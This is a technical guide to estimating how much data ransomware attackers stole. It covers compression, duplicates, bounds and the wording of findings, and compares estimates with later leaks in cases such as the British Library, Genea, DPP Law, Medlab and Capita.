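At the firm, W is 467 GB, N is 2 GB and h is 0.04. If the attackers sent the files uncompressed, r is 1 and S is about 447 GB. If they sent archives with a compression ratio of 1.5, S is about 670 GB.

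The compression ratio, r, affects the result far more than the other inputs. Raising r from 1 to 1.1 adds 45 GB, while raising h from 4% to 5% subtracts only 4 GB. The ratio depends heavily on the kind of file. *Compression ratio*, from the public source code archive Software Heritage, reports 2.20 for about 1.6 million randomly chosen files, each compressed separately with gzip. Files on an office server usually shrink less. When Corel, which sells the compression program WinZip, tested the files on an office network drive, it left out .docx and .xlsx files because those are already zip files and hardly shrink further.

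For a mixture of file types, the overall ratio follows from

1/r = s₁/r₁ + s₂/r₂ + …,

where each s is one type's share of the original volume and each r is that type's ratio. Suppose 61% of a server's data shrinks as well as source code and the other 39% doesn't shrink at all. Then 1/r is 0.61/2.2 + 0.39, or 0.667, and r is 1.5. Averaging the two ratios by volume would give 1.73, which is too high. A server full of recent Office documents, PDFs and photographs would probably stay well below 1.5.

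Measuring the compression ratio is better than assuming it. An investigator can compress the candidate set from a restored backup, preferably with the attackers' own program and settings, and divide the total original size by the total compressed size.

### Duplicates and resent files

The formula assumes that every file crossed the network exactly once. File servers hold many repeated files, and Microsoft says that storing repeated data only once typically saves 30–50% of the space for user documents. Rclone sends every copy, so the formula still gives the right number of source bytes, but the attackers have less distinct information than that total.

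The formula fails if the attackers' tool removes duplicates before sending, as Restic does. If Restic's savings matched Microsoft's figures, 447 GB of file data sent over the network would represent between 639 and 894 GB of files. Investigators would need to test this on a backup too, because Restic may not find the same duplicates.

Resent files cause the opposite error. According to the Rclone documentation, if part of a job fails, the program by default attempts the whole job up to three times. It normally skips files that have already arrived, but with the option `--no-check-dest`, each attempt sends everything again. In the worst case, 447 GB of traffic would represent only 149 GB of files, sent three times. Rclone can also resend just a failed part of a large file, which usually adds much less traffic.

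If the recovered command includes `--no-check-dest`, an investigator should be wary of the traffic total, because it may count some files more than once. Some storage services, including Google Drive, allow several identical files under one name. The attackers' account may therefore also contain the repeated copies, so a direct count there should include each file only once.

### Lower bounds, upper bounds and neither

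A lower bound is a volume the theft must have reached, and an upper bound is one it can't have exceeded. Each bound depends on an assumption, and several records give neither.

| Record | Bound on source bytes | Assumption needed |
|---|---|---|
| SRUM bytes for the attackers' tool, less overhead | Lower | The traffic left the network, and the tool sent nothing twice |
| Firewall total for the attackers' address, less normal traffic and overhead | Lower | The tool sent nothing twice |
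| Files found in the attackers' account | Lower | They came from this victim, and each counts once |
| Sample files | Lower, but very small | They came from this attack |
| Provider's total for the whole line | Upper | The data left by no other line, and r has a known maximum |
| Line's maximum speed × length of the theft window | Upper | As for the provider's total, and the window is right |
| Everything stored on the machines that the attackers reached | Upper | The list of machines is complete |
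| Candidate set | Neither | It becomes an upper bound if the settings cover every run and every tool, and a lower bound if every run finished |
| Staging archive | Neither | It becomes a lower bound if the upload finished |
| Average upload speed × running time | Neither | None would make it a bound, because the speed varies |
| Attackers' claim | Neither | None that an outsider can check |

The two traffic totals remain lower bounds if the attackers compressed the files, because the originals were then larger.

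When a byte count is missing, multiplying speed by time gives an estimate that can be too high or too low. *Hypervisor-based Double Extortion Ransomware Detection Method Using Kitsune Network Features* (2025) describes using rclone to send data to a commercial cloud service over a 1-gigabit fibre line, and reports that fluctuations in speed were hard to avoid, especially with no bandwidth limit set. The "nearly 60 GB" for server A's missing hour is such an estimate, and A could have sent somewhat more.

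An investigator combines the bounds by taking the highest lower bound and the lowest upper bound whose assumptions seem sound. If the lower bound exceeds the upper bound, at least one assumption is wrong, and the contradiction is often a useful clue. For example, if the firewall total exceeds the size of the candidate set, the attackers probably used another tool or resent files.

### Reconciling the firm's four figures

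The 447 GB firewall total already includes what server A sent to the attackers' address, so adding A's 318 GB SRUM count would count that upload twice. Subtracting it leaves about 129 GB for server B and the hour missing from A's SRUM record. Overhead has already been removed from the 447 GB. If the SRUM count still includes it, A sent only about 309 GB of file data and the remainder is 138 GB.

A's missing hour could account for nearly 60 GB of that, which leaves roughly 70 to 140 GB for B. That range covers only what B sent directly, not any files that A uploaded from a shared folder on B. The calculation assumes that everything A sent went to the one address covered by the firewall total.

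If the attackers sent the files uncompressed, they copied 447 of the candidate set's 520 GB, or about 86%, leaving 73 GB uncopied. At half a megabyte per document, that would be 146,000 documents. The firm can't tell which ones, because rclone's default order is close to random. But if the recovered command includes `--order-by size,desc`, rclone sent the largest files first, so the uncopied files are mostly small.

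If the attackers sent archives compressed by a ratio of 1.5, the firewall total of 447 GB represents about 670 GB of files, which is close to the claimed 700 GB. But that is 150 GB more than the recovered settings select, so the attackers would also have had to pack other files. The match with the claim is weak evidence, because compression ratios between 1 and 2.2 would make the firewall total fit any claim from 447 to 983 GB.

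The attackers could also have copied the whole candidate set. That would need an overall compression ratio of only 1.16, and it would not require staging archives. MITRE's *Rclone* (2022), an entry in a public catalogue of attack tools, notes that rclone can compress files with gzip before sending them. Alternatively, A may have sent 309 GB uncompressed while B sent 138 GB in archives with a ratio of 1.5. The total before compression would then be 516 GB, almost exactly the size of the candidate set.

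| Reading | Source bytes | What must be true |
|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed copy with resent files | Less than 447 GB | Some transfers failed and started again |
| Uncompressed copy that stopped early | 447 GB | 73 GB of the selected files never left |
| Files from A, archives from B | 516 GB | B's archives had a ratio of 1.5 |
| Complete copy with light compression | 520 GB | The overall ratio was 1.16 |
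| Archives from both servers | 670 GB | The ratio was 1.5, and about 150 GB came from outside the candidate set |

For A, the evidence so far best supports the interpretation that the data was sent uncompressed. The recovered settings select ordinary files on the servers, and SRUM records show that rclone sent the data. The firm knows much less about B, whose disk is unreadable. A reasonable working range is 440 to 520 GB of source files, but the firm has not yet ruled out 670 GB.

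The *Guide to Integrating Forensic Techniques into Incident Response*, from the US standards institute NIST, advises investigators to consider every plausible explanation in their report and to try to prove or disprove each one. It also acknowledges that sometimes they can't yet draw a conclusion.

### Evidence that would decide between the readings

Most of the readings differ in whether the attackers compressed the files, and several kinds of evidence could show this.

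| Evidence | Expected after an uncompressed copy | Expected after archives with a ratio of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| All files in the backups of A and B | Any total above 447 GB | At least 670 GB |
| Test compression of those backups | Any ratio | A ratio near 1.5 |
| SRUM disk figures on A | Rclone read about as much as it sent | An archive program read about 464 GB and wrote about 309 GB |
| Free space and memory on A | No archive fragments from the theft window | Archive headers, file lists or the command that made them |
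| Attackers' storage | Many files with their original names | A small number of large archives |

Comparing the estimate with the backup total is the easiest check. If the two servers together hold less than 670 GB, the attackers can't have taken that much from them, whatever the compression ratio. The test compression takes longer, but neither check needs new evidence.

SRUM's disk figures have not been tested much, but they should be accurate enough to distinguish 464 GB from 309 GB. If rclone compressed the data itself, its SRUM row would show far more data read than sent, and there would be no separate archive program to find.

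A file count from the storage provider could settle the matter, but MITRE notes that rclone can split large files into pieces during upload, so the number of stored objects can be higher than the number of stolen files.

If the firewall log records internal addresses, investigators can use them to separate A's traffic from B's. The time of A's last session would show whether A was still uploading during the missing hour. A `--max-transfer` or `--max-duration` option in the recovered command could explain why a copy stopped at 86%. If the attackers logged rclone's progress, that log would contain running totals of bytes sent and bytes planned.

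If the firm finds a second transfer tool and it is GoodSync or FreeFileSync, the tool's logs could account for the extra 150 GB file by file, because Ndong found that both keep lists of the files they send. A second copy of rclone with different settings would more likely give the firm another candidate set.

### No evidence of theft and evidence of no theft

Investigators can truthfully write that they found "no evidence of theft" even when they had no useful logs to search. Evidence that nothing was stolen is a much stronger finding, because it requires records that would have shown a theft.

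Let μ be the probability of theft before anyone examines the records, and d the probability that the records would show a theft if one had occurred. If the records show nothing, the probability of theft becomes

μ(1 − d) / (1 − μd).

Suppose the starting probability of theft, μ, is 77%, the share of Mandiant's 2025 ransomware cases with confirmed or suspected theft. If the records had a 50% chance of showing a theft (d = 50%), finding nothing in them lowers the probability only to 63%. It falls to 25% if d is 90% and to 3% if d is 99%, but stays at 77% if d is zero. Nobody can measure d exactly, and 77% is probably somewhat high because it includes suspected cases, but the calculation shows how good the records have to be for finding nothing to be strong evidence against theft.

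In the Medlab case, the firewalls kept only one hour of logs, so d was close to zero for the firewall evidence. According to the Federal Court of Australia judgment, about nine hours after Australian Clinical Labs called in its consultants, they advised it to prepare a statement that "no data has been exfiltrated nor lost". A month later, its chief information officer told the board that the company had detected no exfiltration and so had no reason to believe that anyone's data was affected. It was true that the company had detected no exfiltration, but it didn't follow that there was no reason to believe data was affected. DPP Law made a similar mistake with a firewall that didn't record outbound flows.

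*Ransomware and data protection compliance*, guidance from the UK data protection regulator (the ICO), advises organisations to ask whether they could have detected an upload of personal data if one had happened. If an organisation reports no evidence of theft, the regulator may ask which logs and measures it relied on. Where the logs are inadequate, the guidance suggests assessing whether the attackers had the means, motivation and opportunity to take data, all of which attackers have in most double-extortion cases.

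A finding that no data was stolen doesn't necessarily remove the duty to report. Computer Weekly lists the belief that it does among six myths that the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre want to correct. When attackers encrypt personal data, that is already a breach under UK law, because the organisation loses access to the data. The ICO therefore expects a risk assessment even when no data left the network.

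NVISO handled a negative finding more carefully by checking MEGAsync's cache as well as its logs. The cache listed data stolen from other victims but none from the client. The entries for other victims made the finding more convincing because they showed that the cache recorded stolen data. NVISO also limited its conclusion to MEGAsync, since neither record could rule out theft with another tool.

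If a firewall log covers the whole theft window and every internet line, and shows the nightly cloud backup at roughly its normal size, the lack of any other large transfer is evidence that no large theft took place. A theft of a few hundred megabytes could still be hidden in ordinary web traffic, so the finding should also state the smallest theft an analyst could have detected in the log.

### Wording the finding

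A good finding states which bytes it counts, the period and route it covers, and the assumptions behind it. The following wordings suit different situations, and the first three would suit the firm.

| What the records support | Possible wording |
|---|---|
| A volume sent | "About 440 to 450 GB of data, excluding protocol overhead, went to one outside address during the theft window. This assumes that the firewall log is complete." |
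| A set of files at risk | "The attackers' settings select 520 GB of files. We can't tell which of these files left, so we advise treating all of them as stolen." |
| More than one explanation | "If the attackers compressed the files, the originals may total up to about 670 GB. We are testing this against the backups and will update the figure." |
| Access without proof of copying | "The attackers opened the finance folder. We have not established whether they copied anything from it." |
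| No evidence of theft | "We found no sign of theft, but the surviving logs begin after the attack and could not have shown one." |
| Evidence of no large theft | "The firewall log covers all outbound traffic during the theft window, including the nightly backup. It shows no unexplained transfer above 1 GB." |

Stating the limits of the evidence in the same sentence as the finding is safer than putting them in an appendix, because managers and journalists will tend to shorten "we found no sign of theft" to "no data was stolen".

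The first report to a regulator can give the range and list the tests that remain. If later evidence changes the figure, the investigators should state which assumption was wrong. For example, the estimate could rise from 447 to 520 GB because they discovered that the data in the same theft was compressed, or because they found a second upload. Only the second upload would mean that the attackers sent more data than the investigators had counted.

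### Judging someone else's estimate

False precision is probably the easiest fault to spot. Dividing 465 GB by 1.04 gives 447.115 GB, but a plausible change in the overhead moves the result by several gigabytes, so the three decimal places are meaningless. A narrow statistical margin can also mislead. *Digital Investigation Techniques* (2022), NIST's review of the scientific basis of digital forensics, concludes that digital processes tend to produce systematic errors rather than random ones, and therefore recommends analysing the sources of error instead of quoting an error rate. The review doesn't cover network analysis in detail, but the point applies here too. "447 GB, plus or minus 1 GB" might describe a router's sampling error correctly and still be more than 200 GB too low because the attackers used compressed archives.

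Averaging the readings is no better. The midpoint between 447 and 670 GB is about 559 GB, a volume that neither explanation predicts.

Asking for a single number encourages this fault. *Design Principles for the Construction of a Benchmark Evaluating Security Operation Capabilities* (2026), a proposal for testing AI agents on security work, gives full marks for an estimate of stolen data within 10 GB of the true volume and none for an answer that isn't a number. An agent that reported the firm's volume as "440 to 520 GB, possibly 670 GB" would score zero. The fixed margin is also much stricter for large thefts than for small ones, since 10 GB is about 2% of a 447 GB theft but twice the size of a 5 GB theft.

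Someone reviewing an estimate can ask the following questions.

1. Does the figure count wire, source or published bytes, and are the units decimal or binary?
2. Which machines, internet lines and hours does it cover?
3. Where does the compression ratio come from? A test on the victim's own backup is much better than a typical value.
4. Could the same bytes count twice, for example in a server's total and the firewall's, or because the tool resent files?
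5. What assumption makes each end of the range a bound, and has anyone checked it?
6. Do the records that agree come from different devices? A firewall log and a flow record from the same firewall may share the same fault.
7. Would the estimate be the same without the attackers' claim? If the investigators chose a compression ratio to match the claim, the match proves nothing.
8. Which other explanations did they test, and what evidence would change their minds?
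9. If they found no theft, what is the smallest theft their records could have shown?
10. Does the number of digits match the largest uncertainty? For the firm, "roughly 450 GB sent" is precise enough.

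## How volume estimates compared with the data later published

When a ransomware group publishes the data it stole, investigators can compare its volume with an estimate made without using the leak. Few public cases have both figures. The published volume divided by the estimate is above 1 if the group published more data than investigators had estimated from the records.

### The British Library

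The Rhysida ransomware group attacked the British Library in October 2023. It deleted log files and destroyed some servers, partly to cover its tracks. The damage was so severe that the Library's advisers couldn't be certain how the attackers got in, according to the Library's review, *Learning lessons from the cyber-attack* (2024).

The best record of the volume therefore came from the Library's internet provider, Jisc, which checked its own data after hearing of the attack. It found that 440 GB had left the Library's network at 1.30am on 28 October, six hours before anyone at the Library noticed a problem. Sending 440 GB takes about an hour even at 1 gigabit per second, so the upload presumably started or peaked at 1.30am.

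The Library did not pay. About a month after the attack, Rhysida published 573 GB in more than 490,000 files, according to Computer Weekly's *Rhysida gang stole hundreds of gigabytes of British Library data*. The ratio of published to observed data is 1.30. Rhysida said this was 90% of what it had stolen, the part it had been unable to sell. That would make the whole theft about 637 GB and the ratio 1.45. But nobody outside the group can check the 90% figure, and Rhysida, which auctions stolen data, benefits from appearing to have found a buyer.

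The Library's review equates Jisc's 440 GB with the stolen data, but also puts the stolen files at about 600 GB, or just under half a million documents. Both statements can be true if 440 GB is the amount uploaded, which can differ from the size of the original files. The 600 GB is probably not an independent estimate, because both it and the document count are close to the leak's figures and the Library may well have taken them from there. In that case, its total leaves out anything that Rhysida sold. The advisers' report reached the Library's board on 21 November, before the leak, and may contain an earlier estimate.

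Accounting for protocol overhead makes the gap slightly wider. If Jisc counted whole packets, its 440 GB contained about 423 GB of file data, which is 150 GB less than Rhysida published. Resent files would widen the gap further. The remaining explanations would narrow it.

| Possible explanation | What it would take | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|
| The attackers compressed the files | A ratio of 1.35 for the published data, or 1.5 for the whole claimed haul | Plausible for office files, but unproven |
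| Their tool sent repeated files only once | A saving of about 26% | The Library held many duplicates, but there is no public evidence of such a tool |
| Some data left in other uploads | About 150 GB that Jisc did not flag | Possible, but unproven |
| The two figures use different units | Jisc's figure in binary gigabytes and the leak's in decimal | Lowers the ratio only from 1.30 to 1.21 |

Compression is the explanation that needs the fewest unusual assumptions. The attackers copied whole sections of the network drives used by the Finance, Technology and People teams, which made up about 60% of the stolen content. Most of the rest came from a search for file and folder names containing words such as "passport" or "confidential". Drives like these hold a mix of file types. The overall compression ratio would be 1.35 if just under half the data compressed as well as source code and the rest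 didn't compress at all. The attackers also made backups of 22 databases, and databases usually compress well, but it isn't clear whether the 600 GB includes these backups.

The review's account of the copying doesn't mention compression. The Library could check whether compression is plausible by compressing the leaked files with a few common archive programs. A ratio near 1.35 would fit the published data, and one near 1.05 would practically rule it out. No such test appears to be public.

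An earlier, unnoticed upload is harder to rule out. The advisers found the first sign of the attackers at 23:29 on 25 October, about 50 hours before the large transfer. Uploading 150 GB evenly over that time would require 3 GB an hour, or about 7 megabits per second, which could easily go unnoticed on a large institution's line. The Library believes the attackers were only exploring the network that first night, and staff who watched the activity log afterwards saw nothing similar. Comparing Jisc's hourly totals for those days with an ordinary week might show whether there was such an upload.

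A difference in units can't explain the gap on its own, and may make it larger. If the 573 GB figure uses binary units, as Windows does, the leak contained 615 billion bytes and the ratio rises to 1.40.

### DPP Law

DPP Law, a British firm that specialises in criminal defence, lost access to its network on 4 June 2022. It received no ransom demand, according to Legal Futures' *ICO fines law firm £60,000 after dark web publishes client data*, so no attacker had told it that its data was gone. The Law Gazette reports that the firm reviewed its firewall and server logs over the following week and concluded that nobody had taken anything, which made its estimate zero.

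On 15 July, the National Crime Agency, which investigates serious organised crime in Britain, told the firm that three folders of its data were on the dark web. The folders contained 32.4 GB of court bundles, photographs, police body camera footage and other files. The estimate was zero, so it can't be compared with this volume as a ratio.

The cause of this error is much clearer than at the British Library. The firewall did not record outbound flows, so its logs would have looked the same with or without a theft. Alston & Bird, a law firm that summarised the regulator's penalty notice, reports that the attackers had installed MEGAsync and rclone. The presence of either program is a good reason to suspect theft, and MEGAsync's cache might have listed the stolen files. It isn't clear whether DPP knew about the programs when it reached its conclusion.

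Press accounts differ on how long the firm waited after the National Crime Agency's call before telling the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO). ITPro reports a further 43 days, while Legal Futures, drawing on the penalty notice, reports two. The 43 days run from the attack on 4 June to the report on 17 July. The ICO's *Law firm fined £60,000 following cyber attack* (2025) supports this, since it counts from when the firm became aware of the incident. The ICO's case entry, *DPP Law Ltd* (2025), also ends the period of infringement on 17 July 2022.

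For nearly all of the six weeks that the firm kept quiet, it believed that no data had been taken, and it didn't think that losing access to its files counted as a breach. ITPro's account wrongly says that the firm knew about the theft during that time.

The regulator fined DPP £60,000 in April 2025. The firm disagreed with the findings and said it would appeal, but no outcome appears to be public.

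### Medlab

Australian Clinical Labs also started with an estimate of zero. Its consultants had found no theft, but their only firewall log had no entries from before the ransom note. The Quantum group later published 86 GB of Medlab's data.

The consultants also searched the dark web for stolen files. According to the Federal Court of Australia, their last search was on 1 March, four days after the company called them in. Later that month, the company's chief information officer cited dark web monitoring when telling the Australian Cyber Security Centre that no data seemed to have been taken. But a search in the first week could only have found data the group had published almost immediately, and groups often hold data back while they wait for payment. The company learned of the Medlab leak 111 days after the attack.

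Quantum's ransom note threatened to post the data within 48 hours. One of the consultants dismissed this as a scare tactic, although the court found that they had not looked into how the group usually behaved. The group's record might have made them less confident in an estimate of zero, though it would not have shown how much data was taken.

The Cyber Security Centre's warning put the published volume at "potentially 80gb", while the judgment gives 86 GB. Eighty binary gigabytes equal about 85.9 decimal gigabytes, so both figures may describe the same files. The match could also be a coincidence, since the early warning may have used a rough number.

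### Genea

In February 2025, the Termite group stole data from Genea, an Australian chain of fertility clinics. Genea obtained an injunction against the use or publication of its data, and the court order describes the theft in unusual detail. The teiss article *Termite ransomware group claims massive data theft from Genea's systems* reports that the attackers entered through a Citrix server on 31 January and reached the main file server and the patient management system. They then sent 940.7 GB to a rented DigitalOcean cloud server on 14 February.

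Neither the order as reported nor the press coverage explains how anyone measured this volume. The precision of the figure and the named destination suggest that it came from a traffic record, perhaps from a firewall. The figure is physically plausible, since sending 940.7 GB within 24 hours requires an average speed of only 87 megabits per second.

The published volume is less certain. Cross says in *Genea Fertility cyber attack* that Termite claimed to have up to 700 GB. The Albany Advertiser's *Genea Fertility cyber attack* reports that up to 700 GB was understood to be on the dark web, which may repeat the same claim. In early March, Cyber Daily's *Genea fertility clinic data published by Termite ransomware gang* (2025) confirmed that the dataset was online, but the injunction prevented the outlet from describing its contents.

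If the group did publish 700 GB, the ratio is 0.74, an error in the opposite direction from the British Library's. Compression before the upload can't explain this, because it would make the original files larger than the traffic. If the 940.7 GB includes network overhead, about 905 GB of it was file data, and the ratio rises to 0.77. If Termite also counted in binary gigabytes, its 700 GB is 752 billion bytes and the ratio is 0.83.

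That still leaves about 150 GB unexplained. Termite may have withheld some files, part of the upload may have failed and restarted, or Termite may have uploaded files uncompressed and published them as compressed archives. Withholding seems the most likely explanation, because groups often publish only part of what they steal and Genea's data came out in more than one release, but nobody has shown this.

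### HWL Ebsworth and the attackers' own figures

The figure for the data stolen from HWL Ebsworth, an Australian law firm that the AlphV group attacked in April 2023, may have come from the attackers. Bird & Bird's *Orders against unknown persons*, an article about the firm's lawsuit against its attackers, gives the theft as 3.6 TB in 2.4 million files. Lawyers Weekly's *HWL Ebsworth's hackers hit with final injunction* reports that the attackers gave the same 3.6 TB figure in a threatening email to the firm. HWL Ebsworth may have confirmed the figure later, but without a separate count, comparing it with the leak would test only whether the attackers published everything they claimed to have.

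In the HWL Ebsworth attack, the estimated volume of stolen data apparently didn't match the amount later published, though sources disagree about that amount. The NSW Government's *Cyber incident affecting HWL Ebsworth* reports that the attackers claimed in June 2023 to have published at least 1.4 TB. SecurityWeek gives roughly 1.5 TB, while Cyber Daily gives 1.1 TB and dates the release to September.

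The figures of 1.4 and 1.5 TB may refer to the same data, since 1.4 binary terabytes equal 1.54 decimal terabytes. Confusing the units can't turn either figure into 1.1 TB, so that figure may be a mistake or refer to a different release. Depending on which source is right, AlphV published between 31% and 42% of what it claimed.

### The four cases side by side

| Case | Record behind the estimate | Estimate | Published | Published ÷ estimate | Likely cause of the gap |
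|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British Library, 2023 | Provider's traffic data | 440 GB | 573 GB | 1.30 | Compression, unproven |
| Genea, 2025 | Probably a traffic record | 940.7 GB | About 700 GB, on the group's figure | 0.74 | Partial publication, unproven |
| DPP Law, 2022 | Firewall logs without outbound flows | No theft | 32.4 GB | None | The logs couldn't show a theft |
| Medlab, 2022 | One firewall log, kept for an hour | No theft | 86 GB | None | The log began too late |

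The published volume was 30% above the recorded traffic in one case and 26% below it in the other. The average of the two ratios is 1.02 only because these errors offset each other. In these cases, traffic totals were of the right order of magnitude where they existed, but investigators missed the theft altogether where nobody had a usable total.

Even an exact match would not prove that an estimate was right. Let P be the published bytes, W the wire bytes after subtracting normal traffic, and f the share of the stolen bytes that the group published. As before, r is the compression ratio and h the protocol overhead. If everything crossed the counted line once and the group published the files unpacked, then

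P / W = f × r / (1 + h).

Usually only P and W are known, and h hardly varies, so the same ratio can result from light compression and a full release or from heavy compression and a partial one. Assuming 4% overhead and that Genea's 940.7 GB is wire bytes, the two traffic figures give the following shares.

| Compression ratio | Share published, British Library | Share published, Genea |
|---|---|---|
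| 1 (none) | 135% | 77% |
| 1.35 | 100% | 57% |
| 1.5 | 90% | 52% |
| 2 | 68% | 39% |

The 135% is impossible, so uncompressed files in the one upload that Jisc noticed can't account for everything Rhysida published. Either something reduced the traffic or some of the data left another way. The 90% in the third row matches Rhysida's own claim, but the match is weak evidence because a compression ratio of 1.4 is just as plausible and would give 97%.

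For the same reason, a published volume that matches the traffic could hide two large errors that offset each other. If attackers compress files by a ratio of 1.5 and then publish 69% of them unpacked, the published total roughly equals the traffic. An investigator who took the match as confirmation would underestimate the theft by nearly a third.

The formula changes if the group publishes the same archives it uploaded, because compression then affects the published size and the traffic equally. A complete release should in that case be about 4% smaller than the traffic. Anyone comparing a leak with an estimate therefore needs to know whether the published size is that of the archives or of the files inside them.

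### Which comparisons become public

Comparisons usually leave out victims who pay, because the group then has less reason to publish their data. These victims probably differ from the rest. A company may pay because the theft was large or the files were especially damaging, while a public body may refuse on principle. Large uploads are easier to find in traffic records, so leaving out those cases could make estimates look less accurate than they are. Estimates could instead look more accurate than they are if the companies that pay tend to have the poorest records.

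The effect is stronger for findings of "no theft". Suppose investigators tell 100 victims that nothing left their networks, and they are wrong about 20 of them. If the attackers publish data from half of those 20, the public learns that ten findings were wrong but can't confirm any of the 80 correct ones, because the absence of a leak doesn't prove that there was no theft. Every finding that anyone could check would be wrong, although the real error rate was 20%. DPP Law and Medlab are cases of this kind, so they can't show how often such findings are wrong.

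Leaks can expose underestimates of stolen volume much more easily than overestimates, because a group may publish only part of what it took. A leak larger than the estimate of source bytes shows that the estimate was too low, provided the published files are real and the group didn't pad the release or include the same files twice. A smaller leak doesn't show that the estimate was too high, so an investigator could avoid being proved wrong by giving a very high figure.

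Many official figures for the volume stolen seem to come from the leak itself. Clifford Chance's *Federal Court imposes first civil penalty under the Privacy Act* (2025) and the court's judgment both say Medlab's attackers extracted 86 GB, but that is the size of what the group published. The ICO writes that DPP's attackers took over 32 GB. DPP's firewall had no record of outbound traffic, so the regulator almost certainly took that number from the 32.4 GB published on the dark web. If these figures were treated as estimates, the ratio of published to estimated volume would be 1, because the same number would be used for both.

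The date of an estimate therefore matters as much as its size. The Library says Jisc checked its traffic when alerted to the attack, which suggests it made the measurement before the leak a month later. Genea obtained its injunction on 25 February, before the group released more data in early March. An estimate made before a leak may still not be independent if the investigators had already seen the attackers' claim.

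Regulators and courts add another bias because they publish details mainly when a company has done something wrong. The DPP and Medlab figures are public because both companies faced penalties. A company whose investigators measured a theft correctly and notified everyone on time has little reason to publish its firewall totals. The British Library is an exception, and the ICO's *Statement on British Library's 2023 ransomware attack* (2025) commends it for being open about what happened.

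Court orders can also stop people from checking an estimate against the leaked data. Genea's injunction stopped a reporter who had confirmed the leak from describing it, and HWL Ebsworth obtained a similar order that covered the media. Such orders may well protect patients and clients by limiting the spread of their data, but they also leave the attackers' number as the most widely quoted, because journalists and researchers can't safely measure the leak.

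### No systematic study of accuracy

No published study appears to have compared investigators' volume estimates with later leaks across many cases. The Dutch research on 452 attacks checked whether data appeared on a leak site, which helps establish whether a theft happened but not how large it was. Sophos reports how often its investigators confirmed theft, but not how accurately they estimated its volume.

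A useful study would start with estimates that investigators wrote down before any leak, and the records and assumptions behind them. Someone other than the attackers would then have to measure each leak in bytes, unpack the archives and count duplicate files separately. The study would also have to keep the cases in which no data was published and report how many there were, because dropping them would reproduce the selection effects in the public record.

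Incident response companies are probably best placed to compare estimates with the data later published, because they hold hundreds of unpublished estimates and many already monitor leak sites. Their clients may object, since a wrong estimate could help someone suing the victim. Publishing only the ratio of estimated to published volume, without names or exact volumes, would remove most of that risk.

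The British Library and Genea cases allow a rough estimate of how many cases such a study would need. The standard deviation of their two ratios is about 0.40 on a logarithmic scale, which treats a doubling and a halving as errors of equal size. If that spread were typical, estimating the average ratio to within 10% with 95% confidence would take about 66 cases. Two cases are far too few to establish the spread, so the number needed could be several times smaller or larger.

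## How counts of files and affected people were revised

In the British Library and Genea cases, the published volume differed from the recorded traffic by no more than about a third. Counts of the people in stolen files have changed much more, in one recent case by a factor of 60, without anyone finding a second theft. Investigators have to read the files to count people, and they can make mistakes at several points that don't affect a byte total.

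### From stolen files to a number of people

Investigators start the count from the best set of files available, which may be a recovered copy, a leak, or a recovered file list that they match to the backups. If they have only the candidate set, the count will include people whose files never left the network.

Software first unpacks archives and mailboxes and extracts the text. The file count can rise sharply at this point, because one Outlook mailbox may hold tens of thousands of messages. The count falls again when investigators remove identical copies. Scanned documents have to be converted to text by character recognition, which misreads some letters. Password-protected or damaged files may yield nothing, and investigators must restore a database backup in the right program before they can read it.

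These failures make the count of people too low, because an unreadable file adds its full size to the byte total but adds no people. The failures also take time to resolve. Attackers hit the University of Hawai'i Cancer Center in August 2025, and up to 1.15 million people may be affected. The center attributed its late notifications to the volume of data, the complexity of the encrypted data and the age of the records, according to The HIPAA Journal's *University of Hawai'i Cancer Center* (2026).

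Next, the software searches the text for details that identify someone. A British National Insurance number is easy to find because it has a fixed pattern of letters and digits, but names are harder because they have no such pattern. The software can mistake a nine-digit invoice number for a US Social Security number and count a person who doesn't exist. It can also miss hundreds of real people listed in a table without column headings. Staff usually have to check the doubtful files by hand.

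The same person may appear in a contract, a payroll file and 30 emails, so investigators then merge the records that seem to refer to the same person. The count of affected people will be too high if they miss duplicates and too low if they merge records of different people.

Finally, investigators assign each person to the organisation responsible for the data. Under European and British law, a controller decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor handles it on a controller's behalf. A service company may be the controller for its own staff records and a processor for hundreds of clients. If it adds up its clients' lists, it counts anyone on two of them twice. The total omits people if the company overlooks a client or can't tell whose the records are.

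### Merging too little or too much

Let R be the number of records, M the true number of people, and c the share of surplus records that the matching removes. If it never merges two different people, the count is

M + (1 − c)(R − M).

Suppose the files contain a million records about 600,000 people, so 400,000 of the records are duplicates. If matching removes 90% of the duplicates, the count is 640,000 people, which is about 7% too high. If it removes only half, the count is 800,000, or 33% too high. Duplicates remain when someone has moved house, changed their name or had their name misspelled.

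Looser matching removes more duplicate records but starts to merge different people. Suppose 1,000 people share a name and their birth dates are spread evenly over 80 years. There are about 29,200 possible dates and 499,500 pairs of people, so about 17 pairs share a full date of birth. Matching on name and full date of birth would therefore lose only about 17 of the 1,000 people. If the files give only the year of birth, the same method would count at most 80 people.

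### Capita

Capita is a British outsourcing company that administers pensions, among other services. Attackers broke into its network in March 2023 and took about 974.84 GB of data, according to the ICO's *Penalty Notice* (2025) to the company. They sent 1.76 GB through SystemBC, a program that relays traffic, and about 973 GB mainly through rclone. Capita never gave the ICO a complete breakdown of this data, and the ICO doesn't suggest that all of it was personal.

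Capita reported the number of people in January 2024, nine months after the attack, and corrected it eight months later.

| Capita's role | January 2024 | September 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controller | 1,096,942 | 631,816 | −42% |
| Processor | 2,940,554 | 6,024,221 | +105% |
| Total | 4,037,496 | 6,656,037 | +65% |

The revision corrected errors in the earlier figures and did not reflect a newly discovered theft. Capita explained that duplicates had inflated the controller figure, and that its forensic provider had reached the processor figure without analysing the pension-related services. The controller figure was 465,126 too high and the processor figure 3,083,667 too low, so the combined total was 2,618,541 too low.

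The omitted pension records can't fully explain the processor figure. In the corrected count, Capita's pension company accounts for 5,741,544 of the 6,024,221 people, and the other processors for only 282,677. If the January figure had left out every pension record and been right otherwise, it would have been close to 282,677, not 2.9 million. The other 2.7 million or so may have been pension members whom the provider had already found in other files, duplicates, or records that Capita later assigned differently. It isn't clear from the penalty notice which of these is correct.

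The corrected total of 6,656,037 probably still counts some people more than once. It is exactly the sum of six lists, two for Capita companies acting as controllers and four for those acting as processors, so it includes any overlap between them. A Capita employee whose pension the company also administers could be on two lists. If no list contains duplicates, the number of different people is between 5,741,544, the length of the longest list, and 6,656,037. The number could be lower if the pension list repeats people with several pensions. That list covers 325 pension organisations, according to the ICO's *Capita fined £14m for data breach affecting over 6m people* (2025). The ICO's penalty notice doesn't make clear whether the figures count people or records, because it uses "records", "individuals" and "data subjects" for the same figures.

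The regulator also asked how many people the attack had affected, whether or not the attackers took their data. Capita said it couldn't tell, because only its clients know how many customers they have.

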